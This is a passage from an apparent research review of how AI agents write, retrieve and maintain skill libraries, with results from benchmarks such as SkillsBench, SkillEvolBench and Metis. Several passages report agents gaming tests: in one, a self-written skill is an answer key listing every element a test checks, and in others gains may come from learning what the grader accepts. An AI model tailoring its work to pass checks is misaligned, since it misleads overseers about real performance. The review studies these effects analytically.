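Neither experiment tests whether an agent can learn from its successes. In the earlier one, the models wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they could only write down what they already knew. Some of these skills were vague, such as "use pandas for data processing", which names a Python library but doesn't explain how to use it. In the later experiment, one session read the task and wrote skills but was told not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills.

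Harmful skills probably explain only part of the later losses of 8.1 to 11.5 points. In ten of twelve audited runs with OpenAI's and Google's agent programs, the agent never opened the skills. An agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as one without any, so these runs don't explain the loss. The auditors picked tasks with extreme differences between conditions, though, and these may not be typical. In the Claude runs, both sessions shared one trial, and writing skills could crowd out the task itself. On a file-conversion task, the first session produced a correct file but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial ended while the agent was still writing the skill.

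Some of the skills were bad. One task was to find the mass of a scanned 3D object. The model assumed that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and built a conversion into the skill's script. Two later attempts used the script without checking it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-written skill for this task warned against that assumption. The file must have been somewhat ambiguous, though, since the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too.

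The best self-written skill was an answer key for a task about repairing an unstable web page. In it, the model listed the faulty components and every element the test would check. The agent passed every time with this skill and never with the human-written one. The experiment tested each self-written skill only on the task it was written for, so it did not penalise skills for being too narrow.

The gain from human-written skills is large, but people had matched the skills to the tasks in advance. Many of the most helpful skills also contained details that the tests check, such as an exact file format, so part of the gain may come from knowing what the tests check. There was also no comparison with irrelevant text of the same length, which would be useful because Zhao and colleagues found a placebo effect.

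Human-written skills helped most where models presumably knew least. In the earlier version, they added 51.9 points in healthcare and 4.5 in software engineering. In the later version, short skills did better than exhaustive ones, although only five tasks had exhaustive skills. The skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In these cases, the skill's author had typically prescribed one correct but complicated method without explaining when a simpler one would be enough.

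### Skills learned from experience

In SkillEvolBench, Lei and colleagues let agents write skills after they had attempted a task and seen the test results. The benchmark has 180 tasks in six work settings, including debugging code, processing data and scheduling meetings. Each setting has five families of six related tasks. The agent learns from the first three tasks in each family. A separate model call reads a summary of each attempt and can add or revise a skill. They then freeze the skill library and give the agent the other three tasks. One of these hides the need for the skill inside a broader request, one offers a tempting shortcut, and one requires several skills together.

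Several of the ten models got better at the tasks they had learned from and worse at new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro revised its own skills after failures. When it repeated the learning tasks with the finished library, it solved 53% of them, compared with 40% without skills. On the held-out tasks, its success rate fell from 35.6% to 32.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 39% to 49% on the learning tasks and from 37.8% to 32.2% on the held-out ones. Skills that are too narrow would produce this pattern.

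Averaged over all ten models, giving the agent shortened records of its earlier attempts worked better on the held-out tasks than any form of skill library.

| What the agent had | Held-out success compared with no skills (points) |
|---|---|
| Records of earlier attempts | +2.9 |
| Starter skills, updated after every attempt | +0.8 |
| Self-written skills, updated after every attempt | +0.4 |
| Starter skills, updated after failures | −0.7 |
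| Starter skills, never updated | −2.4 |
| Self-written skills, based on the task description alone | −2.6 |
| Self-written skills, updated after failures | −2.6 |

These differences are small, since each model faced 90 held-out tasks and 2.9 points is fewer than three tasks per model. The records also had an advantage, because the system supplied them from the right family, while an agent with skills had to choose from a library covering the whole setting. But the result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents rely more on full records than on condensed notes. Lei and colleagues conclude that models throw away useful details when they turn a record into a skill.

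More space for details did not solve this. When Lei and colleagues required the model to add a script, reference file or other resource at each update, the libraries grew, but success on held-out tasks mostly stayed flat or fell. Gemini 3 Flash ended up with one of the largest libraries, and its success rate fell from 35.6% without skills to 27.8% with them.

The starter skills did little good even though people had edited them. This seems to contradict the SkillsBench result, but Lei and colleagues had deliberately left gaps in the starter skills for the agents to fill. A skill that covers only the basic case may steer an agent wrong on a harder one, whoever wrote it.

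Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a better outcome in *SkillLearnBench*. On 20 tasks from 15 fields, every learning method they tested beat having no skills, though none was best across all tasks and models. Their test probably requires less transfer because it uses more instances of the same task, whereas Lei and colleagues changed the setting or added a trap. Learned skills helped on tasks with a clear, repeatable workflow but were less effective on open-ended ones. Stronger models did not reliably write better skills, as Lin and colleagues also found.

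### Keeping the history instead

The natural alternative to a skill library is in-context learning, where the agent keeps its past tasks in the prompt and the model draws on them directly. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on five sequences of 100 linked tasks, covering law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. Each sequence runs roughly from easy to hard.

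Agents that worked through a sequence of tasks with their history, feedback and a growing skill library scored an average of 0.07 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents that started every task afresh. They did better in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field. To measure the library's contribution, Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 on three of the fields with the history and feedback but no way to save skills. On tasks with valid outputs in every condition, the average score was 0.469 with a fresh start, 0.585 with history and feedback, and 0.582 with the skill library as well, so adding the library did not raise the average.

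The averages obscure a difference between kinds of task. Skills raised exact-answer scores in five of six comparisons and made no difference in the sixth, but the history alone did better on open-ended answers in five of six. Wei and colleagues found a similar split on CL-Bench between carrying out a procedure and discovering something. Some of the learning may also be shallow. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's exact-answer score rose from 0.321 to 0.857 both with and without skills, and part of that gain could come from the agent learning what form of answer the grader accepts.

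GPT-4o, a much older model, built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. Guan and colleagues think that it saved many narrow skills instead of merging related ones. Its score on valid outputs still rose by 0.077, not far behind GPT-5.3-Codex's 0.098. GPT-4o was not tested without skills, but a gain that large with a little-used library suggests that most of its improvement also came from the history.

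Skill libraries can still save space in the prompt. A history of 100 tasks may fit in a prompt, but a history of 10,000 probably won't, and the model has to process the whole prompt at every step. A library that works as well as the full history but takes up less space would be worth having for that reason alone, though it wouldn't show that the agent had learned anything it couldn't have learned from the history.

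### Written advice or code

A skill can also fail to transfer because of its form. *Metis* (2026) compares skills stored as text and as code on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that agents operate through 457 functions. GPT-4o attempted the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the records of its attempts into either written advice or callable programs. In one test, the agent repeated the tasks with a memory built from all 90. In the other, it did the tasks in sequence with a memory built only from earlier ones. Without a memory, the agent solved 63.3% of the tasks.

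| Test | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks again | 78.9% | 75.6% |
| Tasks in sequence | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Difference (points) | 5.6 | 22.3 |

The differences show how much of the benefit was limited to the tasks that the memory came from, not a decline over time. Some loss is unavoidable, because an agent meeting tasks in sequence starts with an empty memory. The researchers had also removed one broken program by hand before the repeat test, which helped code memory in that test. But an empty start can't explain why code memory did 10 points worse than no memory at all when tasks came in sequence.

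*Metis* explains that a program built from one record may fit only that task or even reproduce a mistake. Written advice does less damage because the agent can ignore it, but a program runs as written. The agent tended to trust the program's result, even when it was empty or wrong, instead of checking the apps again.

Code did far better for Cheng and colleagues, but their agent started with only web search, so new tools gave it new abilities. In AppWorld, the agent could already do everything through the existing functions, so new code could only bundle steps together. On tasks the agent solved under all three conditions, code still cut the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) by 54%, and text cut it by 38%.

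The Metis system therefore stores lessons as text first and turns a written plan into code only after the agent has selected that plan for several tasks. The model writing the code receives the plan and the users' requests but not the records, which keeps one task's constants and mistakes out of the program. Every program must suit at least two requests with different structures, and details such as names and dates become parameters that the agent fills in.

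Waiting for a plan to recur before turning it into code seems to help mainly when new tasks differ from old ones. On new tasks similar to those it had learned from, Metis scored 66.1%, compared with 65.5% for SkillX, a rival that doesn't wait, and 54.8% for an agent without memory. On a test with less familiar combinations of apps, Metis kept most of its lead over the agent without memory, scoring 60.1% to that agent's 51.8%, while SkillX fell to 54.8%. The two systems differ in other ways too, but a version of Metis that wrote code after every task also scored lower than the full system on a smaller test, 63.2% to 66.7%.

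Hiding the records is consistent with the finding that records beat skills in SkillEvolBench. An agent reading a record can ignore details that don't apply, whereas a program with those details built in will use them every time.

### Earlier libraries in mathematics

Researchers had doubts about reuse before most of these benchmarks existed. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems that store mathematical tools and had both been reported to improve accuracy. LEGO-Prover writes proofs for a proof checker and saves lemmas, small proved results that later proofs can cite. Of more than 20,000 lemmas, only one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE, which writes Python functions for maths problems, ended with 15 functions. Across 3,201 questions, it reused two of them, in three correct answers. Versions of both systems that couldn't reuse anything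 did about as well.

Two later studies suggest that the gains came from extra computing. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini and again found no lemma that was used directly in two verified proofs. Each attempt cost about 6 to 14 times as much as an attempt by a simpler method, and with equal budgets the advantage disappeared. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave TroVE and a version without a library 15 model calls each per question. The original study had reported 20% for TroVE and 12% for the simpler version. With equal calls, and after a bug fix that helped TroVE, the scores were 25% and 24%.

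These results are dated because the systems ran on models far weaker than today's, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the questions offered little to reuse. The two functions that TroVE did reuse are still informative, because a competent model can write either from scratch. One checks whether a number is prime and the other whether it is a perfect square. A skill is valuable only if it is new to the model and needed again. In school and competition mathematics, the procedures that come up most often may be the ones a model already knows. This explanation fits the small gain from human-written skills in software engineering and the large gain in healthcare.

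### What short runs leave open

None of these experiments is long enough to distinguish a plateau from a slow start. SkillEvolBench empties the skill library before each new setting, so the library never draws on more than 15 learning tasks. The sequences in ContinualSkillBench have 100 tasks, and the comparison of text and code in *Metis* has 90. An average over 100 tasks also can't show whether the benefit was still growing at the end. To find out, researchers would have to measure performance on the same held-out tasks at several points in a much longer run, using the plain history and irrelevant text as controls.

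Small libraries also avoid problems that a long-running agent would face, such as picking the right skill from hundreds and removing outdated ones. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence on how much skills help comes from agents that start with a blank slate and receive a hand-picked skill. It is designed to compare agents given no skill, a hand-picked skill or a free choice from an installed library, each with and without memory from earlier work. The tasks come from researchers in materials science and biology, and there are no results yet.

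## Finding the right skill in a large library

A stored skill helps only if the agent finds it when a task needs it, and each added skill gives the agent more to search through. Libraries can also grow faster than any agent learns, because users install skills from public collections. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites an analysis that counted 2,179 publicly listed skills on 16 January 2026 and 40,285 on 5 February.

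### From the library to the prompt

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex use a method called progressive disclosure. At the start of a task, the program around the model puts the name and a short description of every installed skill into the prompt. During the task, if the model judges that a description fits, it requests that skill, and the program adds the full text to the prompt. In the example of the shop's orders, the model would see a line such as "use when a server returns results in numbered pages". It would have to recognize that the order server does this before it could read the rule for when to stop.

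The alternative is similarity search, as in Voyager, where the prompt includes only the few skills closest to the task. Both methods exist because whole libraries don't fit in a prompt. The library in *Skill Is Not Document* (2026) contains 21.2 million tokens.

With progressive disclosure, the model may open the wrong skill or none at all, and a long list of skills uses many input tokens. When Liu, Chen and Zhang installed 1,000 irrelevant skills, average input per run rose from 485,000 to 1.95 million tokens.

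Similarity search can also pick the wrong skill. A request to total a year's orders may need a skill for handling numbered pages, but its wording is closer to a skill for financial reports. Short descriptions often leave out the detail needed to choose between skills. In tests of *SkillRouter* (2026), a system trained to pick skills, results fell by 31 to 44 points without the skills' full text. Two skills can also each suit a task but conflict when used together, a problem that *Skill Is Not Document* addresses.

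### Accuracy and library size

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how accurately models choose the right skill as a library grows. The libraries held between 5 and 200 synthetic skills, each with a name and a one-line description. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a task and the list, and had to answer with one skill's identifier. Both chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200.

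Li fitted the results with the formula

accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ),

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy has fallen to half of α, and γ sets how steep the fall is. For GPT-4o-mini, α is about 0.97, κ is 91.8 and γ is 1.72. With 200 skills, (200/91.8)^1.72 is about 3.82, so the accuracy is 0.97/4.82, or 20%. GPT-4o had a slightly lower κ of 83.5, although it is the stronger model. That may be noise in the fit.

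The fitted curve is a smooth slope that is steepest at about 42 skills, although Li describes the fall as a phase transition. The way the libraries were built may explain much of the fall. The 200 skills came from 40 categories, with five versions in each. A small random sample contains mostly one version per category, while the full library contains all five. The last column of the table gives the score a model would get if it always found the right category and then picked one of its skills at random.

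| Skills in the library | Fitted accuracy, GPT-4o-mini | Right category, random skill |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

The two columns are close enough to suggest that the models mainly had trouble telling related skills apart. This is only a rough check, since some versions were probably easier to distinguish than others.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Li started with 5 to 20 distinct skills and added one or two competitors for each, which had similar descriptions but did something else. For example, a skill for adding numbers got a competitor that computes their average. With 20 distinct skills, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were both right every time. When the 20 skills were ten pairs with similar descriptions, accuracy was 18 to 30 points lower, even though the library was the same size. With ten skills and two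 competitors each, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o-mini 37%.

The experiment tested at most 20 distinct skills, so it does not show that larger libraries are harmless. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) tested somewhat larger libraries with a model trained to decide when a skill is worth calling. Adding 20 skills from unrelated fields to a library of 18 did not lower the model's success rate. Adding 50 lowered it from 24.2% to 21.4%, even though the model never called any of the added skills.

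The numbers in the formula should not be applied to current models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024. For a library of 1,000 skills, the formula gives GPT-4o-mini an accuracy below 2%. Three open models from 2026 found between 58% and 83% of the skills they needed among more than 1,000, although they could name up to five and the other skills were unrelated to the task. Newer models also differ in the library size at which their selection gets worse. In *SkillCoach* (2026), which also tested selection alone, DeepSeek V4 Flash became clearly worse with about 26 extra skills, while the most robust performance held up until about 195. The lasting result from Li's experiments is the effect of similar descriptions.

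### Wrong skills and unopened skills

Li's models had to pick a skill, but a working agent can carry on without one, which is a more common failure than picking the wrong skill.

Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, studied both failures with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks from SkillsBench. They first gave the agent only the skills known to help with its task, then libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills that included them. Averaged over both models, the pass rate was 8, 14 and 21 points lower with these libraries than with the helpful skills alone.

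To find out where the loss came from, they sorted the runs into three groups: those in which the agent opened no skill (n), those in which it opened at least one unhelpful skill (m), and those in which it opened only helpful ones (o). If π is the share of runs in a group and ρ is that group's pass rate, the overall pass rate is

p = π_n ρ_n + π_m ρ_m + π_o ρ_o.

The pass rate can fall because runs move to worse groups, which Song and Wei call skill shadowing, or because agents do worse within the same group, which they call context overhead. With a star for the values in the small library, the overhead is

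π*_n (ρ*_n − ρ_n) + π*_o (ρ*_o − ρ_o),

and shadowing accounts for the rest of the loss. With 202 skills, the pass rate in the helpful-only group was 45%, compared with 52% in the small library. Without any skill opened, it was 7%, compared with 12%. The overhead is therefore 0.12 × 0.05 + 0.88 × 0.07, or about 7 points, which leaves 14 of the 21 points for shadowing. Only the shadowing figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

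| Model and library | Only helpful skills opened | Some unhelpful skill opened | No skill opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, helpful skills only | 88.0% | 0% | 12.0% |
| Both, 202 skills | 52.6% | 8.9% | 38.5% |
| Haiku 4.5, helpful skills only | 80.9% | 0% | 19.1% |
| Haiku 4.5, 202 skills | 29.3% | 4.8% | 65.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, helpful skills only | 97.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, 202 skills | 81.4% | 14.0% | 4.5% |

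Most of the averaged "shadowing" effect comes from Haiku, which stopped opening skills. The term suggests that a wrong skill hides the right one, and this did happen to Sonnet on a task that involved counting coins in a Mario video. The description of a skill called video-frame-extraction fitted the request better than those of the helpful skills. For Sonnet alone, shadowing accounts for 4 of 15 lost points, and the uncertainty is too large to say whether either cause is real.

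The groups also contain different tasks. When Sonnet opened no skill, it passed at least 80% of the time, presumably because it skipped skills on tasks it could already do. The decomposition shows where the loss appeared but cannot prove that choosing a different skill would have prevented it.

The choice of tasks may have inflated the starting score. Song and Wei kept a task for a given model only if each of the task's human-written skills had raised the pass rate by at least 4 points when tested alone. This left 38 of 176 combinations of task and model. The filter makes sense, because a benefit can only be lost on tasks where the skills helped to begin with, but it means the loss on a typical task is probably smaller.

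Some skills may also have passed the screening by luck. The small library had about 14 runs per combination. If the screening used a similar number, one extra success would add 7 points to a skill's score, enough for a useless skill to pass the threshold. If the same runs also counted towards the starting score, that score is too high. This doesn't explain why the loss grew from 8 points with 52 skills to 21 with 202, since both losses are measured from the same starting score. It also has little bearing on how often agents opened the helpful skills.

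Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *SKILL-USE* that the problem can start in much smaller libraries. They put one relevant skill into Claude Code together with 0, 9, 19 or 29 randomly chosen others. Most of the loss occurred by ten skills, especially for weaker models, and going from 10 to 30 changed little. In nearly all the failures, the agent never called a skill. Wrong choices stayed at a few percent or less and involved skills with broad descriptions, such as one for software architecture.

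This looks like the opposite of Li's curve, where the first 20 skills did no harm, probably because Li's models had to choose a skill. Even a few irrelevant skills in the list may make a model less likely to open any of them, while confusion between similar skills arises only when the library has enough of them. The flat stretch after ten doesn't extend to large libraries, though. In Song and Wei's experiment, the share of runs that used only helpful skills fell from 80% with 52 skills to 53% with 202.

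How often a model opens skills also depends on the program it runs in. In the main comparison by Han and colleagues, GLM-5.1 opened the relevant skill on 32% of tasks in Claude Code and 71% in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.8 opened it on 94% in Claude Code and 88% in Codex. In Claude Code, the two models followed a skill equally well once they had opened it. Putting the full skill text in the prompt from the start mainly helped the models that seldom opened skills, and it barely changed how well they followed the instructions.

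### Choosing while working

Liu, Chen and Zhang tested whether models overlook skills because they can't recognise them or because they are busy with the task. They gave GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 tasks from SkillsBench, with the helpful skills and up to 1,000 irrelevant ones installed. While working on the tasks, the models opened 73.6% of the helpful skills when there were no irrelevant ones and 27.4% when there were 1,000. In about half of the runs with 1,000 irrelevant skills, they opened no skills. When the same models saw the same list but only had to name the skills they would need, they found 73.9% of the helpful ones.

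The models found 98.4% of the helpful skills when the same selection test included no irrelevant ones, so the second figure shows that irrelevant skills made recognition harder too. But the models were much worse at selecting skills while working, and an instruction to consider skills first only partly fixed this. On a subset of ten tasks, models told to plan their use of skills listed 40% of the helpful ones in their first response, compared with 71% when they only had to select skills. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills for a cruise-control task, but opened only one and failed the task.

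The descriptions of the irrelevant skills seem to cause the interference. On the same ten tasks, with 1,000 irrelevant skills in the list, the models opened 18.6% of the helpful ones. When Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced the irrelevant entries with placeholders of roughly the same length, this rose to 63.9%. Hiding only the descriptions worked about as well, so prompt length was not the main problem. The test can't show which feature of the descriptions interferes, because with the irrelevant entries blanked out, the helpful skills were the only readable ones.

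Final scores can hide this failure. Averaged over the three models, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts was 29% without skills, 52% with the helpful skills alone and 39% with 1,000 irrelevant ones added. The extra skills wiped out more than half of the benefit, but the agents still did better than with no library, so this is not library drift. For MiniMax M2.5, however, only 2.5 points of benefit remained. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 31% of the helpful skills instead of 81%, yet its score fell by less than 3 points. A strong model can often solve a task without the skill, so an agent's scores may stay level while it uses less and less of what it has learned.

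Pushing models to open more skills also has a drawback. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that touched on a skill's topic but did not need its procedure. On these tasks, the models that used skills best elsewhere tended to be the worst at leaving them closed. When a model followed a skill only partly, it usually did worse than it did without the skill.

### A separate selection step

The simplest remedy is to have a model choose up to five skills before the work starts and show the agent only those. In tests by Liu, Chen and Zhang with 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, this raised GLM-5's score from 42.7% to 58.5%. It also cut total token use by more than two thirds, because the agent's context no longer included the full list at every step.

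At 10,000 skills, the list becomes too long even for a separate model call. Liu, Chen and Zhang therefore had a model write search queries for different parts of the task, ran a similarity search for each, and let the model choose from the pooled results. Agents using this hybrid method solved 50.4% of tasks, compared with 41.5% using a single similarity search. With 1,000 skills, the median wait before the agent could start work was already 41 seconds. The agent also can't recover a skill that the selection step missed, even if the need for it becomes obvious halfway through the task.

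### Hierarchies

A hierarchy splits one large choice into several small ones. Li had the models choose a category first and then a skill within it. In the larger libraries (60 to 120 skills), this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to 83–85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%.

The test favoured the method because the categories matched the groups from which the library was built. It also counted some harmless choices as errors. Skills within a group were near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", but only one counted as correct, even though an agent that picked the other would presumably still have got the sum right.

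In principle, a hierarchy can support very large libraries. If a model chooses among b options at each level and is right with probability a, finding one of N skills takes about log_b N choices and succeeds with probability a^(log_b N). With ten options per level and 95% accuracy, the model would find the right skill 86% of the time among 1,000 skills and 74% of the time among a million. Real skills rarely divide into such clean categories, and a wrong choice at the top level excludes the right skill from all later choices.

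*Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) describes a tree of this kind, with broad fields at the top and single skills at the bottom. When the collection becomes too large, the system chooses which skills to include in the tree based on how often they have been used. This could disadvantage an agent's newest skills, which have had little chance to be used.

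### Dependency graphs

Some tasks need several skills, and the supporting ones may have little in common with the request. *Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by linking skills in advance. The system records a dependency when one skill produces a file that another can use, and a language model proposes further links.

When a task arrives, the system scores the skills by how well they match its meaning and its exact words. It then spreads these scores through the graph by repeating

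s_new = r p + (1 − r) Tᵀ s,

where s holds the current scores, p the initial ones, T describes how much score passes along each link, and r is the share that comes from the initial scores at each round. Scores can flow backwards along a dependency. A request to count pedestrians in a video might match a counting skill, which then passes some of its score to the skill that extracts the frames. The agent receives at most eight skills.

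Liu, Li and colleagues compared this with giving the agent access to the whole library and with plain similarity search. The table gives the average score of GPT-5.2 Codex on SkillsBench, in percent.

| Skills in the library | Whole library | Similarity search | Graph-of-Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32.5 | 21.2 | 32.1 |
| 500 | 26.0 | 20.7 | 31.4 |
| 1,000 | 27.4 | 21.5 | 34.4 |
| 2,000 | 26.7 | 23.8 | 31.3 |

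The graph made no difference at 200 skills but kept the agent's results roughly level as the library grew tenfold. When scores could spread only forwards, from a skill to those that use its output, the result with 1,000 skills fell from 34.4 to 25.3. That was worse than the 29.3 without any spreading, presumably because skills for later steps crowded out the ones the agent needed first.

In the Graph-of-Skills experiments, similarity search did worse than giving the agent the whole library, but in the experiments by Liu, Chen and Zhang it did better than giving the agent the full list of descriptions. One possible reason for the difference is that Graph-of-Skills and the similarity search it was compared with both gave the agent shortened versions of the skills, which makes a missing helper harder to replace. Each setting also had only two runs.

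A larger problem is that the comparison had no condition without skills. In the earlier SkillsBench experiment, GPT-5.2 solved 30.6% of tasks with no skills. The model version and set-up differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but none of the three methods may have benefited much from the library. The graph may only have prevented a large library from doing harm.

The graph also depends on how well the skills are documented. In the library of 200, 59 skills had no links, so for them the method works as an ordinary search. Removing half the descriptions reduced the share of needed skills the method found by about 15 points. The system does not correct its links when a task fails, which a continually learning agent would need it to do.

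### Trained routers and better descriptions

Researchers can train a router, a component that chooses skills for the agent. *SkillRouter* raised average task success across four coding agents compared with the best untrained router, and the more capable agents benefited more. Its test had only 75 queries, while *SkillRet* (2026), a later benchmark for this problem, has 4,392.

When an agent keeps writing new skills, its library soon differs from the one its router was trained on. *The Router Within* (2026) reduces this problem by using the internal states of the agent's own fixed model to choose skills. It runs each skill through the model once, then uses two small trained components to compare the resulting states with those for the task. Adding a new skill requires one more pass but no further training.

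*Skill++* (2026) changes the descriptions instead. When a new skill arrives, the system compares its description with those of similar older skills and rewrites it to clarify the difference. With the original descriptions, most errors occurred when a similar new skill displaced an older one or when generic and duplicate skills filled the available slots. Rewriting almost eliminated the first kind of error and halved the second. It also worked better than continuing to train the search model. This is probably the most relevant remedy for a library of self-taught skills, where new skills tend to resemble old ones. Even so, new skills ranked first in only 56.9% of searches based on their own text, up from 51.9%.

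### Has the limit gone or moved?

The remedies let agents use much larger libraries. With the hybrid method, agents solved 52.9% of tasks when only the helpful skills were installed and 50.4% when there were 10,000 others, a drop of only 2.5 percentage points with a library far larger than those in Li's experiment. But the share of helpful skills that the selection step found fell from 91.4% with 10 irrelevant skills to 87.9% with 100, 81.9% with 1,000 and 72.2% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase caused a larger drop than the last, and at some point task success will presumably fall too.

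That point may come much sooner for an agent that writes its own skills. Liu, Chen and Zhang drew their extra skills at random from a public collection, whereas a learning agent tends to save many variants of the same procedure, which are much harder to tell apart. Better search can do little to distinguish two skills whose descriptions and contents are nearly the same, so someone has to merge them or delete one.

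For a library of a few dozen distinct skills, a separate selection step should be enough. If an agent with such a library still stops improving, a direct test is to put the right skill into its prompt by hand. If the score rises, the agent had the skill but failed to find or open it. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely the skill itself or the model's ability to follow it.

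## Outdated, conflicting and surplus skills

Before an agent can merge or delete skills, someone has to identify what is wrong with them. Suppose an agent has a skill for totalling a shop's orders. If the shop's server starts including cancelled orders in its responses, the skill is outdated and the total will be too high. If the agent saves one skill that subtracts refunds and another that ignores them, the two conflict. If it saves fifteen versions for fifteen shops, most are surplus. Each one works, but together they make the right skill harder to find.

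These faults produce no error message in written skills, which are text in a prompt that no program checks against the world. The agent with the outdated skill still gets a number from the server. The two conflicting skills probably both worked on the tasks they came from, so neither looked wrong when the agent saved it. A surplus skill may do harm even if the agent never opens it, by causing the agent to overlook a better one. The only symptom is a somewhat higher failure rate, which looks just like a run of harder tasks. Faults are slightly easier to detect in skills stored as code, because calling a function that no longer exists causes a crash, though a changed default setting usually doesn't.

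### Skills that the world has outgrown

Outdated skills seem to be common. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) found at least one outdated assumption in 22 of the 49 real skills they examined.

Finding such assumptions automatically is difficult because most changes in the outside world don't matter. An outdated version number can be harmless in a comment but break the procedure in an installation command. Fan and colleagues built a monitor, SkillGuard, that has a language model list what a skill refers to and mark which of those items it depends on. SkillGuard then checks only the marked items against package registries, web addresses and other public sources.

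Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on DriftBench, a set of 880 cases. In 281 cases a change had made a skill outdated, and in the other 599 nothing important had changed. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in those 599 cases, while a simpler monitor that tested every address and version number had a false alarm rate of 40%. But SkillGuard missed many real faults, so a skill that passes its check may still be outdated. Even when given a description of what had changed, it caught only 76% of the faults with the best model and 24% with the worst. On 49 real skills, where it had to discover the changes itself, it flagged 14, including 12 of the 22 known to be outdated. Fan and colleagues later concluded that the other two flagged skills were outdated as well.

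Stale skills are much easier to repair once the fault is known. A model told only that a skill was stale repaired it in 10% of cases, compared with 78% when it was also given the faulty assumption and the evidence against it. These figures may be too high, because the test checked only that the new value had replaced the old one, not that the skill worked. All three attempts to repair a skill after a change in login method failed.

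Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Repo2Skill-Evo*. It covered 105 new releases of 57 software projects, and 1,158 skills for using those projects. Language models drafted the skills from the old code, and experts corrected them. Each agent then received the old skills and a full record of the official code changes, and had 50 turns to update the skills. A typical release made 92 lines of the skills obsolete.

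If G is the set of obsolete lines and R is the set of lines the agent removed or changed, the score is

F1 = 2 |G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|).

The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 69.7%, and the worst, on MiniMax-M2.5, averaged 29.9%. For example, if 92 lines were obsolete, an agent would score about 70% by changing 67 of them, leaving the other 25 in place, and changing 33 other lines unnecessarily.

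GPT-5.4 caught 75% of the obsolete lines but changed nearly three lines for every obsolete one, while MiniMax-M2.5 caught only 23%. Naming the affected files raised the average score on the 20 hardest releases from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right file was only part of the difficulty.

Duan and colleagues chose releases that had made skills obsolete, so their results don't show how often releases do this. They also didn't test whether the updated skills still helped an agent. They did compare using the original skills with reading the source code for each task. On ten tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 5.9 out of 10 with neither, 8.7 with the skills and 8.6 with the source code. Reading the code took about five times as many tokens, but the current code can't be out of date. For software that changes every few weeks, reading the code may be better than using a skill that needs repair after each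 release.

### Damage from repeated edits

Any update to a skill can also damage something that was right. *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou et al., 2026) studied this with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a stronger one, Qwen3.7-plus. When the small model fails a task, the stronger model attempts it too, compares the two attempts and edits the skills. The system keeps an edit only if the small model then solves the task. In the full system, the stronger model can look up the reason for each earlier edit and reread the attempts behind it. The paper also tested a version without this history.

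They describe three kinds of damage, which they call skill drift:

- **Case-specific drift:** A rule for reading numbers from scanned documents shifted towards keeping units, as in "10 mg", then towards dropping units that the question already gave, and then changed again for currencies. Each edit suited the latest case.
- **Skill bloat:** Without the history, the library for spreadsheet tasks grew to 50 rules, including repairs for particular cells such as P6:Q6. The full system needed six rules.
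- **Destructive updates:** One rule contained a working method for calculating tiered bonuses. An edit that fixed a different failure pushed it towards a general instruction to write executable code, which weakened the bonus calculation.

The small model averaged 43.5% across five benchmarks without skills, 58.7% with skills edited without the history, and 66.8% with the full system. Editing without the history lost about a third of the full system's gain, but the skills still raised the average by 15.2 percentage points.

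Surplus rules were not the only problem. In mathematics, the score fell from 54.8% to 27.4% without the history, close to the 22.4% without any skills, even though the library had only one more rule, five instead of four. A failed search can't explain the drop either, because the whole skill file was in the prompt, so the rules themselves must have been worse. Each score comes from a single run, with 124 questions in mathematics, but 27 points is a large difference.

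Each of these edits had passed a test, but only on the task that prompted it. Rerunning a few older tasks that depended on the same rule would probably have caught the destructive updates.

### Retirement and the Ratchet experiment

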